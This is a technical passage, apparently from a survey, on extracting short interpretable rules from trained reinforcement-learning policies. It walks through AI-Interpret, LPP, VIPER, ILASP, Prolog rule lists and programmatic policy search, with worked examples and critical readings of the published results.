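| *ego_is_crossing* | The policy's own car is crossing the intersection |
| *same_lane* | A given vehicle is in the same lane as the policy's car |
| *obs_front* | A given vehicle is directly in front of it |

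The designers let the rule learner choose whichever distance cut-off between 0 and 100 suits the data. The Mouselab grammar instead offers a fixed set of thresholds. For the value of stopping, for example, it includes 15 and 25 but nothing in between, so no rule can use a threshold of 20.

The policy has three actions: slow down, keep the same speed, and speed up. For each action, Veronese and colleagues compute how often the extracted rules lead to it when the policy chose it, which they call the *activation rate*. This rate was high for slowing down and speeding up but lower for keeping the same speed. They explain that the policy keeps the same speed in a wide variety of situations, and that holding a low speed is quite different from holding a high one.

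That explanation suggests that the vocabulary is missing information about velocity. All six predicates depend only on the vehicles' positions, although the raw state also includes their velocities, so no rule can distinguish a slow car from a fast one. A predicate for the car's own speed would be a natural addition, and repeating the extraction with it would show whether it raises the activation rate.

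The same researchers measured *feature coverage*, the share of tests in the extracted rules that use a particular predicate. The predicates for distance and crossing vehicles dominated, while *same_lane* and *obs_front* hardly appeared. The designer could consider removing these two to make the search smaller.

A high activation rate is weak evidence that the vocabulary is adequate, because the rate covers only the moments when the policy took the action in question. A rule that recommended speeding up in every state would score 100% for speeding up. Low coverage can also mislead, because predicates overlap. A car directly in front is often close as well, so a rule may test distance instead of *obs_front*. Removing a predicate and repeating the extraction is a safer test than counting how often it appears.

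### Reducing the hand work

In the human planning study, Skirzyński and colleagues spent about two weeks analysing the problem and creating the DSL, and about five days running the code. A grammar saves some of this effort because it can generate over 14,000 tests from 41 predicates written by the designer.

Features can also be composed directly from the raw state variables. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) build a large pool of candidate features this way and select those that help a decision tree imitate the agent. They tested the method on simulated traffic. For the intersection, such a pool might include the difference in speed between two cars, even if nobody had specified it. However, a feature made from several nested operations may be accurate but hard to put into words.

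*Predicate invention* goes further and creates new predicates during learning. EXPIL (Sha et al., 2024) derives predicates for games from a trained neural agent, so the designer has to supply fewer of them. Garrido-Merchán groups it with methods that train a logical policy rather than describe a finished neural one. But if a person cannot state what an invented predicate means, a formula containing it is not readable, even if it is short.

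Language models can also write first drafts of the vocabulary. Garrido-Merchán points to work that he and Puente published in 2025, in which language models drafted the rules of expert systems, programs that act on an explicit set of rules. Asking a model for predicates is less risky than asking it for finished rules, because a wrong rule leads directly to wrong actions. A useless predicate adds some computing time, but the search checks predicates against the recorded behaviour and will usually leave it out of the formula.

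This filter checks only whether a predicate helps predict the policy's actions. If the code for "a vehicle is crossing" actually tests whether any vehicle is nearby, the predicate may still predict well and end up in the rules with a misleading name. Someone therefore has to read the code of every predicate that appears in a final formula. When formulas have only a few tests each, this takes far less time than writing the whole DSL by hand.

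### The researcher's expectations

If researchers choose the vocabulary, their expectations may shape the resulting rules. This concern matters most for human data. The procedure for building the DSL starts with strategies that researchers already believe people use, although Skirzyński and colleagues present their method as more objective than manual inspection, in which people may introduce strategies based on their preconceptions.

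They argue that AI-Interpret tolerates an imperfect DSL because it works with the demonstrations that are easiest to describe with the available predicates. They therefore expect even a highly incomplete DSL to yield approximate descriptions of some strategies. Their results fit this. The search missed the strategy of stopping after two 24s, but it recovered four strategies from the manual list.

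The reply addresses incompleteness better than bias. The demonstrations that are easiest to describe tend to match the designer's concepts, so the selection favours behaviour the designer expected. The partial descriptions are also not labelled as partial. Without the manual list for comparison, the sibling-by-sibling rule would have looked like a complete strategy.

That list took about 120 days of manual work. The proposed refinement loop depends on comparing the output with such a list, which a researcher in a new field will not have. And if the designer adds predicates until the output matches the manual analysis, the match no longer shows that the method could have discovered those strategies independently.

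A DSL is easier to challenge than an analyst's intuition, because other people can read it, change it and repeat the search. Choosing the predicates also doesn't determine how the search will combine them. The designers supplied the predicate "the previous click revealed a sibling of this node", but the search built a strategy around it and assigned a large share of the clicks to that strategy. The researchers suspect that the manual analysis had placed most of those clicks under a more general strategy.

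In a stricter test, a second researcher would write another DSL for the same data without seeing the first set of rules. If both DSLs led to rules that allow the same clicks, the result would be harder to attribute to either designer's expectations. Agreement would be weaker evidence if both researchers had started from the same textbook list of strategies.

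## Finding a short formula that imitates the rollouts

Once the rollouts are recorded and the predicates written, a program can search for a formula, but there are too many to try them all. The easiest of the six games Silver and colleagues studied was Nim, in which two players take turns removing matchsticks from two piles and whoever takes the last one wins. They calculated that a search through complete formulas might have to consider more than 13 billion to find a winning one. They ran such a search for six hours, and it found none. Their own method, *Logical Program Policies* (LPP), took about a second on the same kind of laptop.

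LPP is fast because it searches only through the predicates and uses a standard decision-tree learner to combine them. AI-Interpret runs LPP in a loop to keep the formula short and to handle demonstrations that no short formula can describe.

### Turning clicks into truth values

Take the Mouselab run in which the player reveals leaf 3 (-24), leaf 6 (24) and leaf 1 (48), and then stops. The three clicks are positive examples, which the formula should accept. The negative examples are clicks that the player could have made in the same situations but that the source policy rates as worse. Here are all three positive examples and four of the negative ones, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

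| Pair | Nodes seen so far | Click | *observed* | *leaf* | *48 seen* | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | leaf 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| 2 | none | a first-level node | 0 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| 3 | leaf 3 | leaf 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| 4 | leaf 3 | a second-level node | 0 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| 5 | leaves 3 and 6 | leaf 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| 6 | leaves 3 and 6 | leaf 3 again | 1 | 1 | 0 | negative |
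| 7 | leaves 1, 3 and 6 | leaf 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | negative |

The decision to stop has no row of its own. The rule policy stops when the formula rejects every click, so the formula only has to do that when the 48 is visible.

Each pair is now a list of truth values, such as (0, 1, 0) for pair 1. The learner has to find a logical test that separates the positive lists from the negative ones, a well-studied problem that doesn't require any information about trees, leaves or rewards. In this table, all three positive pairs have the list (0, 1, 0) and no negative pair does, so a formula that separates them perfectly must exist.

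### Growing a tree and reading off the formula

A decision-tree learner splits the examples using one yes-or-no question at a time. It picks the question that leaves the resulting groups least mixed, then repeats this within each group. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of positive examples in a group. It is 0 for a group of one kind and 0.5 for an even mixture.

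The learner compares the three possible first questions:

- *leaf* separates off two negative pairs and leaves a group with three positive and two negative ones. That group has impurity $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$. It contains five of the seven pairs, so the weighted average is $5/7 \times 0.48 \approx 0.34$.
- *observed* separates off only pair 6 and leaves three positive and three negative pairs, for an average of $6/7 \times 0.5 \approx 0.43$.
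- *48 seen* separates off only pair 7, and also scores 0.43.

The tree therefore starts with *leaf*. Among the five remaining pairs, *observed* and *48 seen* each remove one negative example, so the learner picks one of them at random and uses the other next. If *observed* comes first, the finished tree is:

- Is it a leaf? If not, reject the click.
- If so, has the player already revealed it? If so, reject the click.
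- If not, is a 48 visible? If so, reject the click. If not, accept it.

To turn the tree into a DNF formula, the program follows each path that ends in "accept". It joins the answers along the path with AND, writing NOT for each "no". This tree has one such path, which gives **leaf AND NOT observed AND NOT 48 seen**. If a tree has several accepting paths, the program joins the resulting groups with OR.

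The learner is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an earlier test. This makes it fast, but some tests in the formula may be unnecessary. Silver and colleagues found redundant tests in a formula for one of their games and suggested pruning formulas afterwards.

### Balancing simplicity against fit

One tree gives one formula, but LPP compares many. It adds predicates to the table one at a time, starting with those that have the highest starting probability in the grammar. After each addition it grows several trees with different random choices, five in the experiments of Silver and colleagues. Each tree yields a candidate formula $f$, which LPP scores by Bayes' rule:

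$$P(f \mid D) \;\propto\; \underbrace{\prod_{j} p(f_j)}_{\text{prior}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\prod_{t} \pi_f(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{likelihood}}$$

Here $D$ is the record, $f_j$ is the $j$-th predicate in the formula, and $\pi_f$ is the rule policy. The prior favours formulas with few, simple predicates. The likelihood is the probability that someone who chooses at random among the actions the formula allows would make the recorded choices. It therefore favours formulas that allow the recorded actions and few others.

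Suppose each of the three predicates has a starting probability of 1/10. The three-test formula then has a prior of 1/1,000. Its likelihood for the recorded run is $1/6 \times 1/5 \times 1/4 = 1/120$, and its score is 1/120,000.

The search can produce a shorter candidate earlier, when the table contains only *observed* and *48 seen*. Pairs 1 to 5 then look identical. Three of the five are positive, so the tree accepts them all, which gives "NOT observed AND NOT 48 seen". This formula has a prior of 1/100, but it allows 12, 11 and 10 clicks at the three steps, so its likelihood is 1/1,320 and its score is 1/132,000.

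After one run, the two formulas score almost the same, because the shorter formula's better prior nearly makes up for its worse fit. A second run of the same kind increases the longer formula's lead from a factor of 1.1 to about 12, because the prior counts only once while the likelihood counts for every run. Another two-test formula, "leaf AND NOT observed", fits the three clicks as well as the three-test formula does. But it still allows clicks after the 48 appears, so it gives the recorded stop a probability of 0, which makes its score 0.

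LPP also uses the prior to decide when to stop adding predicates. A formula's score can't exceed the starting probability of any predicate in it, because all the other factors are at most 1. Once the next predicate's starting probability is below the lowest score among the formulas LPP has kept, no formula using that predicate can beat that score.

Silver and colleagues tested these design choices on new layouts of their six games, and LPP won every time. When they replaced the grammar's probabilities with a prior that treated all predicates alike, the success rate fell to 44% in a chess endgame and 78% in a chasing game, but stayed at 100% in the other four. They also gave 10,000 of the predicates to a neural network as inputs. The network won every game of Nim but never won at two of the other games. With so few demonstrations, good predicates aren't enough without a preference for simple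 combinations of them.

However, these formulas were long, with the best one for each game using between 9 and 97 predicates. LPP's final policy was a weighted vote among the 25 best formulas, which is no easier to read. LPP was designed to learn to play from a few examples, so AI-Interpret adds restrictions to make the result readable. It keeps only the highest-scoring formula and limits its length.

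### How one click can defeat the search

The likelihood is a product, so a formula that forbids even one recorded action scores 0, however well it fits the rest. Sensible policies can take actions that an otherwise good formula forbids. For example, suppose the player in the increasing variance tree has revealed all six leaves without finding a 48, and the best two are 24s on different branches, so their routes are tied. Clicking the second-level node on one route reveals a 4 or an 8 half of the time, which makes that route better. If the value is negative, the player can take the other route. The expected gain is $(4 + 8)/4 = 3$ points for a fee of 1, so an optimal policy makes this click.

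The formula "leaf AND NOT observed AND NOT 48 seen" forbids this click. Ties like this arise in roughly one run in ten, so a record of 64 runs contains about seven. The search could add an OR-group for them, but that group needs predicates that detect ties, and there may be other exceptions. If LPP finds no formula that fits them all, it returns the constant "false", which gives a policy that never clicks and earns 0 on average.

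Silver and colleagues describe a simple remedy for noisy demonstrations, which is to assume that the source policy acts at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$. If $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, each factor in the likelihood becomes

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,\pi_f(a_t \mid s_t) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 13 possible actions, a forbidden click multiplies the score by about 0.00008 instead of 0. In a test on Nim, the researchers made one action in five random. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the search found no formula consistent with the record. A very small positive $\varepsilon$ worked well, even though the true rate of random actions was 0.2. A large $\varepsilon$ produced oversimplified formulas, with everything they didn't explain counted as noise. The researchers conclude that a positive $\varepsilon$ helps mainly by keeping candidates that match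 the demonstrations almost perfectly.

The tie-breaking clicks are optimal and recur in situations of the same kind, but this assumption treats every unexplained action as an isolated slip. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore designed AI-Interpret to look for groups of similar actions that are hard to describe, and to remove whole groups until a short formula fits the rest.

### The AI-Interpret loop

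The inputs are the demonstrations, the DSL, the source policy's average return, and a few settings. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Evaluate the predicates on every recorded state-action pair, and sort the pairs into clusters with similar lists of truth values.
2. Run LPP on each cluster separately, and use the result to give the cluster a value, $V(C)$.
3. Pool the remaining clusters. Hold back part of each for checking and run LPP on the rest, allowing up to $d$ tests in each AND-group.
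4. Run the rule policy for each formula that passes the check, and estimate its return. If any return reaches a share $\alpha$ of the source policy's return, output the simplest such formula and stop.
5. Otherwise drop the cluster with the lowest value and go back to step 3.

The value of a cluster is

$$V(C) = P(f_C \mid C) \times \frac{|C|}{|D|}$$

where $f_C$ is the best formula for that cluster alone and $|C|/|D|$ is the cluster's share of all recorded pairs. A cluster has a high value if it is easy to describe and covers much of the behaviour. For a fair comparison, $P(f_C \mid C)$ has to be a proper probability, scaled so that the candidates for one cluster add up to 1. The unscaled product of prior and likelihood gets smaller with almost every extra pair, so it would penalise large clusters simply for being large.

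The algorithm clusters individual pairs instead of whole runs, so it can keep most of a run and remove only the awkward click at its end. The removed click does not become a negative example, so the formula's fit is the same whether it accepts or rejects that click.

In an example with invented numbers, a source policy with a return of 40 has produced 200 clicks and $\alpha$ is 0.7, so a formula must earn a return of at least $0.7 \times 40 = 28$.

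| Cluster | Clicks | Share | $P(f_C \mid C)$ | $V(C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hidden leaves, before any 48 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| B: second-level nodes, after all leaves are visible | 36 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| C: first-level nodes, to settle a tie | 10 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| D: a few unusual clicks | 4 | 0.02 | not needed | ignored as too small |

The algorithm begins with clusters A, B and C. Suppose no formula within the length limit fits all three. It then drops C, which is easier to describe than B but covers far fewer clicks. With A and B, the search gives these results:

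| Most tests per group | Return | Share of 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no formula fits | none | rejected |
| 2 | 24 | 60% | return too low |
| 3 | 35 | 87.5% | accepted |
| 5 | 37 | 92.5% | good enough, but longer |

The algorithm outputs the three-test formula because it is the simplest one whose return clears the threshold, even though the five-test formula has a higher return. The rollouts in step 4 also include the situations in which the source policy would have made the dropped clicks. If ignoring those clicks lowers the return below the threshold, the algorithm rejects the formula.

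Some newer systems also use task performance to select rules. In 2025, *Deduction with Induction* introduced HRL-ID, which extracts first-order rules (rules with variables that stand for objects) from an agent's play in Atari games. HRL-ID revises the rules according to how well they work and uses them to guide the agent during training, whereas AI-Interpret describes a policy that has already been trained.

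### The settings and their trade-offs

Skirzyński and colleagues used the following settings:

| Setting | Published value | Effect of raising it | Effect of lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the return, $\alpha$ | 0.7 | Accepted rules earn more, but may be longer or may not exist | Rules get shorter, but may leave out valuable behaviour |
| Tolerance, $\delta$ | 0.025 | More rules pass that narrowly miss the threshold | The threshold becomes stricter |
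| Tests per group, $d$ | 5 | The search can describe more clusters, but takes longer and may return rules that are hard to read | The algorithm has to drop more clusters |
| Smallest cluster considered | 2.5% of the record | More rare behaviour disappears at the start | The algorithm spends rounds on tiny clusters |
| Rollouts per return estimate | 100,000 | Estimates are more precise but slower | A formula may pass or fail by luck |

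A high $\alpha$ combined with a low $d$ may leave no acceptable formula, even after the algorithm has dropped most of the clusters, whereas almost any sensible rule of thumb passes if both are low. The limit $d$ applies to each AND-group (or each path through the tree), so it does not directly restrict the number of groups. A tree with up to five questions on every path could contain as many as 31 questions. The researchers' trees had between 1 and 8 nodes, with an average of 2.75.

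Choosing the number of clusters involves another trade-off. Using more clusters makes each removal more precise, so it discards fewer clicks that a formula could have described, but each cluster then contains less evidence of how easy it is to describe. The researchers compared clusterings of different sizes to find the point beyond which more clusters barely improved the overall value. They ran AI-Interpret for several numbers of clusters near this point and kept the tree with the fewest nodes, choosing the shallower tree if two were tied.

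The paper's prose and pseudocode treat the tolerance $\delta$ differently. In the prose, a formula passes if it reaches $\alpha - \delta$, or 67.5% of the source policy's return, while in the pseudocode it must reach $\alpha$ itself, or 70%. The result on one task fits the prose better, since all ten runs returned the same formula, which earned 69.8% of the optimum. The 70% threshold should have excluded this formula, unless a separate estimate of its return came out slightly higher.

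The threshold tests only the formula's return, so a formula can pass it while clicking quite differently from the source policy. Human-Interpret, which describes policies that may perform poorly, replaces the ratio with a limit on the difference between the formula's return and the policy's.

### The rules for three planning tasks

The three main tasks are the increasing, decreasing and constant variance trees. The decreasing variance tree has its largest rewards and losses on the first level, and in the constant variance tree the highest reward is 10 on every level. Skirzyński and colleagues extracted a rule for each tree from 64 demonstrations of the optimal policy.

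| Tree | Extracted rule | Return of the rule | Optimal return | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing variance | Click the deepest hidden nodes until a 48 appears | 39.17 | 39.97 | 98% |
| Decreasing variance | Click all the first-level nodes | 28.47 | 30.14 | 94% |
| Constant variance | Search the lower two levels for a 10, then check the leaves above it | 7.03 | 9.33 | 75% |

The rule for the increasing variance tree looks like the three-test formula, but its published return is about half a point lower than the 39.68 that the earlier hand calculation gives for the version that clicks only leaves. With 100,000 rollouts, that gap is far too large to be chance.

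The wording "deepest hidden nodes" explains the lower published figure. In 18% of runs, none of the six leaves shows a 48, and the deepest hidden nodes are then on the second level and, after those, the first. No 48 can appear on these levels, so the rule makes six more clicks. They reveal which of the tied routes is best, which is worth only about 3.1 points on average, but they take away 6 points, for a net loss of 2.9 in these runs. That lowers the average return over all runs by 0.52, from 39.68 to almost exactly the published figure. With 8 and 128 demonstrations, AI-Interpret found rules that earned 99.4% and 99.2% of the optimum, which matches the leaf-only version.

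The "deepest" version probably won with 64 demonstrations because it allows the source policy's tie-breaking clicks, which the leaf-only version forbids. It therefore accepts more of the recorded actions but earns slightly less. A reader who took the rule literally would also wrongly believe that the optimal policy always opens the whole tree when it finds no 48.

In the decreasing variance tree, the best of three first-level nodes is worth 31.5 points on average. Subtracting three click fees leaves 28.5, close to the published 28.47. A player who stopped at the first 48 would find the same best node with fewer clicks and earn about 29.2. This stopping rule takes only one more test, but the simpler rule already earned well over 70% of the optimum, so AI-Interpret did not have to add it.

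The rule for the constant variance tree has more steps. The player clicks first- or second-level nodes on the route with the highest expected total until one of them shows a 10, then clicks the two leaves above it. If the best route now passes through the 10, the player stops. Otherwise, the player goes back to clicking first- or second-level nodes. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) describes the output of this approach as a lossy simplification of the source policy, and here the rule loses a quarter of the return.

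The proportion of recorded pairs that AI-Interpret kept does not predict this loss. Across the tests with different numbers of demonstrations, it kept about 53% of the pairs for the decreasing variance tree and 52% for the constant variance tree, but the rules earned 94% and 75% of the optimum, respectively. In the decreasing variance tree, most of the money is on the first level, so the algorithm can drop clicks elsewhere with little loss. In the constant variance tree, every level matters equally. For the increasing variance tree, AI-Interpret kept 84% of the pairs.

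### Testing whether the clustering helps

To test whether the clustering was necessary, Skirzyński and colleagues compared AI-Interpret with two simpler methods. One was plain LPP with the same length limits. The other, Binary-Interpret, discards demonstrations at random. It removes half of them when the search fails, and when the search succeeds it puts some back and draws a new sample. It repeats this until it has found roughly the largest number of demonstrations it can describe.

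The researchers added a fourth tree, in which the rewards reach 2 on the first level, 10 on the second and 20 on the leaves. With 8, 64 or 128 demonstrations for each tree, this made 12 problems, and they ran every method ten times on each. The table shows how often each method found a formula:

| Tree | LPP | Binary-Interpret | AI-Interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing variance | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
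| Decreasing variance | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Constant variance | 6 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Fourth tree | 1 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Average return as a share of the optimum | 19.5% | 31.1% | 87.3% |

The published average success rates are 27% and 37.5% for the two simpler methods, LPP and Binary-Interpret, and 100% for AI-Interpret. But the individual results add up to 26 successes out of 120 (22%) for LPP and 40 out of 120 (33%) for Binary-Interpret, so AI-Interpret's advantage is slightly larger than the published averages suggest.

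LPP found a formula less often when it had more demonstrations. It succeeded in 15 of 40 runs with 8 demonstrations, 7 of 40 with 64, and 4 of 40 with 128. This would make sense if a single awkward click can make the search fail, because a larger set of demonstrations is more likely to contain one.

Random discarding helps only if some of the runs are free of awkward clicks. If half of all runs contain one, a random sample of eight runs has only a 1 in 256 chance of containing none. AI-Interpret can remove the awkward clicks from every run and keep everything else. With 8 demonstrations, Binary-Interpret had exactly the same results as LPP, probably because it stopped searching when the next change would involve eight runs or fewer. The comparison therefore tests random discarding on at most eight of the 12 problems.

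The difference in average return comes almost entirely from the failures, which count as 0. Among successful runs alone, the formulas earned about 90% of the optimum for LPP, 93% for Binary-Interpret and 87% for AI-Interpret. Most of the two simpler methods' successes were on the increasing variance tree, where all three methods do well, so their higher percentages don't mean that they find better formulas. The results show that the clustering helps mainly by making it possible to find an acceptable formula at all.

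AI-Interpret's formulas did not always improve with more data. On the constant variance tree they averaged 91% of the optimum with 8 demonstrations but 75% with 64 or 128. On the fourth tree they averaged 83% with 8 demonstrations, 70% with 64 and 75% with 128. A larger set of demonstrations contains more varied behaviour, and the algorithm stops dropping clusters as soon as a formula clears the threshold $\alpha$. Several of these results are close to 70%, so a researcher who wants a better rule should try a higher $\alpha$ before collecting more rollouts.

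The comparison also lacks a version of LPP with a small $\varepsilon$, which would tolerate occasional mismatches. Silver and colleagues had already found that this let the search succeed when some demonstrations didn't fit, and it is much simpler than clustering. It might work less well here, because the exceptions in an optimal policy are systematic and a tree learner would still receive them as positive examples. The results show that AI-Interpret beats plain LPP and random discarding, but not how much of its advantage this tolerance would provide.

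## Choosing another rule learner: trees, logic programs and program search

AI-Interpret returns one short formula and drops behaviour that the formula can't cover, which suits a reader who wants to learn a strategy. An engineer who wants to prove that a controller never fails may prefer a long decision tree that copies the source policy closely. A formula that only classifies actions as allowed or not allowed is also awkward for a task such as driving, where each action is a number. Several other learners can imitate a trained policy, and they differ in what they produce and the resources they need.

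### Decision trees that weight costly mistakes

VIPER, from 2018, builds on DAgger, the loop that collects the states an imitation reaches and labels them with the source policy's actions. Plain DAgger counts every disagreement equally. Bastani and colleagues instead weight each state by how much the worst available action would lose there:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the source policy's expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its expected return if the first action is $a$. Two states from the increasing variance tree show the effect:

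| State | $V(s)$ | Worst action | Its $Q$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing revealed | 40 | stop | 0 | 40 |
| A 48 revealed | 48 | a needless click | 47 | 1 |

Suppose the record contains 10 states of the first kind and 90 of the second, and the decision tree is so small that it must give the same answer in every state. "Stop" matches the source policy in 90% of the states but earns nothing. "Click a hidden node" matches it in only 10%, but earns more than 30 points on average, because opening every node uses 12 points and the best leaf is worth about 43. The learner picks "stop" if the states are unweighted, but picks clicking once the weights make the first kind of state count for 400 and the second for 90.

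Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case, essentially a corridor with a prize behind a side door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The policy "always go left" makes the optimal choice everywhere except at the door, so it misses the prize and earns nothing, while "always go right" is wrong almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum.

In each round, VIPER extends the record as DAgger does. It then samples a training set from the record, picking each pair with probability proportional to its weight, and fits a new tree to this set with CART, a standard greedy tree learner. Because the weights affect only the sampling, CART needs no changes.

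The weight depends on the worst possible action, even if the tree makes a much milder mistake. At the start of a Mouselab run, clicking a first-level node instead of a leaf loses at most 1 point, but that error also counts 40 times. VIPER may therefore use part of a small tree for distinctions that hardly matter, in states where some other action would be much worse.

When a source policy provides probabilities but no $Q$ values, Bastani and colleagues use $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ in place of $Q$. With two actions at probabilities 0.98 and 0.02, the weight is about 3.9, and at 0.6 and 0.4 it is about 0.4. The weight measures how much more probable the network makes one action than the other. It is a good measure of how harmful a mistake would be only if the network is more confident in states where mistakes do more harm.

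The main result was a large reduction in tree size. For the Atari game Pong, with seven measurements such as the ball's position as inputs, these were the smallest trees that reached a given score:

| Score in Pong (maximum 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

A tree with three nodes (one test and two possible answers) was enough for a perfect score at balancing a pole on a moving cart. At the other extreme, a tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes to earn 4,014 points, compared with 4,189 for the network.

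*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* objects that VIPER's trees are too large for people to read. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

The VIPER tree's smaller size matters more when a machine does the checking. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the measurements in a given state could change before a Pong tree switched to another action. This took under 3 seconds per state for the VIPER tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the DAgger tree with the same score.

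Trees of this kind also handle ties differently from a DNF formula. A tree outputs one named action for each state, so "click leaf 3" and "click leaf 6" would count as different actions. If the source policy picks among the six leaves at random at the start of a Mouselab run, the training data would pair the same state with different actions. The researcher would have to merge the six actions into one, such as "click a hidden leaf", before fitting the tree.

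### Short rule sets from a logic solver

*Inductive logic programming* learns general rules from examples and background knowledge. Veronese and colleagues use ILASP, which writes its rules in answer set programming, a language in which a solver works out what follows from a set of facts and rules. Their background knowledge includes only the variables and their ranges, and everything else comes from the record.

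Each recorded step becomes one example with three parts: a *context* that lists the facts true at that moment, an *included* action that the rules must produce, and *excluded* actions that they must not produce. Here are two invented moments from the intersection task, with one other vehicle on the road:

| Part | Moment 1 | Moment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Vehicle 3 is crossing, 15 units away | Vehicle 3 is not crossing, 70 units away |
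| Included | *slower* | *faster* |
| Excluded | *idle*, *faster* | *idle*, *slower* |

The action *idle* means keeping the same speed. In the encoding, the first context contains facts such as `obs_is_crossing(3)` and `obs_is_close(3, 20)`, which means that vehicle 3 is less than 20 units away. These two rules fit both moments:

```
slower :- obs_is_crossing(V).
faster :- obs_is_far(V, D), D >= 50.
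```

The sign `:-` means "if", and V can be any vehicle. Both rules need all their conditions. Without its only condition, the first rule would also produce *slower* in moment 2. Without the threshold of 50, the second would produce *faster* in moment 1, because a vehicle 15 units away is also more than 10 units away.

In a third moment, vehicle 3 is still 70 units away, but vehicle 7 is crossing and the policy slows down. Both rules apply. The first produces the included action, but the second produces *faster*, which is excluded. The solver therefore has to add a condition to the second rule or replace it.

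ILASP searches for the rule set that fits all the examples with the fewest conditions and conclusions in total. It compares complete rule sets, whereas a greedy learner can choose a poor first test and never revise it. This makes the search harder, because the solver has to rule out all shorter rule sets to show that one is the shortest.

A short rule set can still contain unnecessary tests. Veronese and colleagues list ten rules learned from one of two robots that fetch marked shelves in a simulated warehouse. One easy-to-follow rule is to turn right when carrying a marked shelf if there is a delivery point to the east. But four of the ten include a distance test that is always true, such as "at least 0" on a scale from 0 to 3. Readers should delete such tests before interpreting the rules.

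The encoding also treats every action not taken as wrong, even if it was equally good. In the warehouse, three left turns have the same effect as one right turn. Veronese and colleagues suggest that such substitutes make the robots' movements hard to capture. The activation rate, which measures how often the rules produce the action that the policy took, peaked at almost 30% for the whole rule set. Since rules that satisfied every example would score 100% on those examples, either the solver left many decisions unexplained or the rules did not carry over to other runs. The encoding could instead treat as wrong only the actions that the source policy rates as worse, as Skirzyński and colleagues did for Mouselab.

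### Ordered lists in Prolog

Garrido-Merchán writes his rules as an ordered list. Prolog tries the clauses from the top, and the first one whose conditions hold determines the action. One of his lists for the key-and-door task begins roughly like this:

1. If there is a path to the goal, follow it.
2. Otherwise, when standing on the key with the door still closed, pick it up.
3. Otherwise, if there is a path to the key, follow it.
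4. Otherwise, when next to the door with the key, open it.
5. Otherwise, when carrying the key, walk to the door.

The first clause can leave out the key because a path to the goal exists only once the door is open. Until then, Prolog moves on to the later clauses. A reader can't interpret a clause in such a list without the ones above it, whereas each AND-group of a DNF formula can be read on its own. The printed list also ends with two unconditional clauses, "move up" and "move right", the second of which can never take effect.

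The learner follows FOIL, a greedy algorithm from 1990. It builds candidate clauses, each with an action and up to three tests. It scores each clause by multiplying its coverage of the remaining states by its precision, the proportion of covered states in which the clause gives the right action. States count for more if the source policy visits them often. The learner adds the best clause to the list, sets aside the states it covers, and repeats the search on the rest. The final clause has no tests and gives the most common remaining action.

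For the control problems, Garrido-Merchán compared the lists with CART trees, VIPER trees and an earlier method in which unordered rules vote on the action. All of them used DAgger. The table shows the return of the list minus that of the alternative, averaged over six settings from 2 to 12 bins per measurement:

| Alternative | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| CART tree | -78.5 | -15.0 |
| VIPER tree | -76.2 | -14.0 |
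| Voting rules | +59.0 | +62.6 |

On CartPole, the list did not beat either tree in any of the 15 training runs. The Acrobot result looks like a smaller but consistent loss, although Garrido-Merchán describes it as a match. The list again won none of the 15 runs, and the confidence intervals exclude zero.

The averages understate how well the CartPole list does at its best. With 12 bins it scores 479.6, close to the network's 489.8, but it needs about 120 clauses to do so, too many to take in at a glance. With 2 bins it has nine clauses and scores about 210. If the trees do about as well as the network, the 2-bin setting alone explains more than half of the average deficit.

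Garrido-Merchán attributes the loss to the list format, because a tree can reuse one test for many branches and a list can't. Placing the thresholds where a tree would put them did not close the gap. But he also proves that a list with enough clauses, and enough tests in each, can assign any action to any cell of the grid. The limit on clause length and the greedy search may therefore matter as much as the format.

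The choice between a list and a tree mattered much less when both used the same relational predicates. In DoorKey, relational trees worked on new grid sizes as well as the Prolog list did. On the original size, the trees agreed with the source policy in about 98.7% of states, compared with 90.7% for the list.

### Program search guided by a network

A program can calculate a number, such as how hard to accelerate, from earlier sensor readings as well as current ones. Verma and colleagues call their framework *programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning* (PIRL), and their search algorithm *neurally directed program search* (NDPS). The designer first writes a *sketch*, a grammar that fixes the general form of the program and leaves gaps for conditions and numbers.

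For the racing car, the sketch allows if-then-else conditions that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering device that sets its output from three quantities: the current error, the sum of recent errors, and how fast the error is changing. The search then works as follows:

1. Train a neural policy and record a set $H$ of sensor histories from its runs.
2. Generate a pool of programs that imitate the network closely, run them, and start from the one with the highest return.
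3. Run the current program, add some of the histories it produces to $H$, and look up the network's actions for them.
4. Generate programs with a similar structure, giving priority to short ones, and tune their numbers.
5. Keep the program $e$ whose outputs are closest to those of the network $e_N$, and return to step 3 until the return stops improving.

The distance in step 5 is

$$d(e) = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert$$

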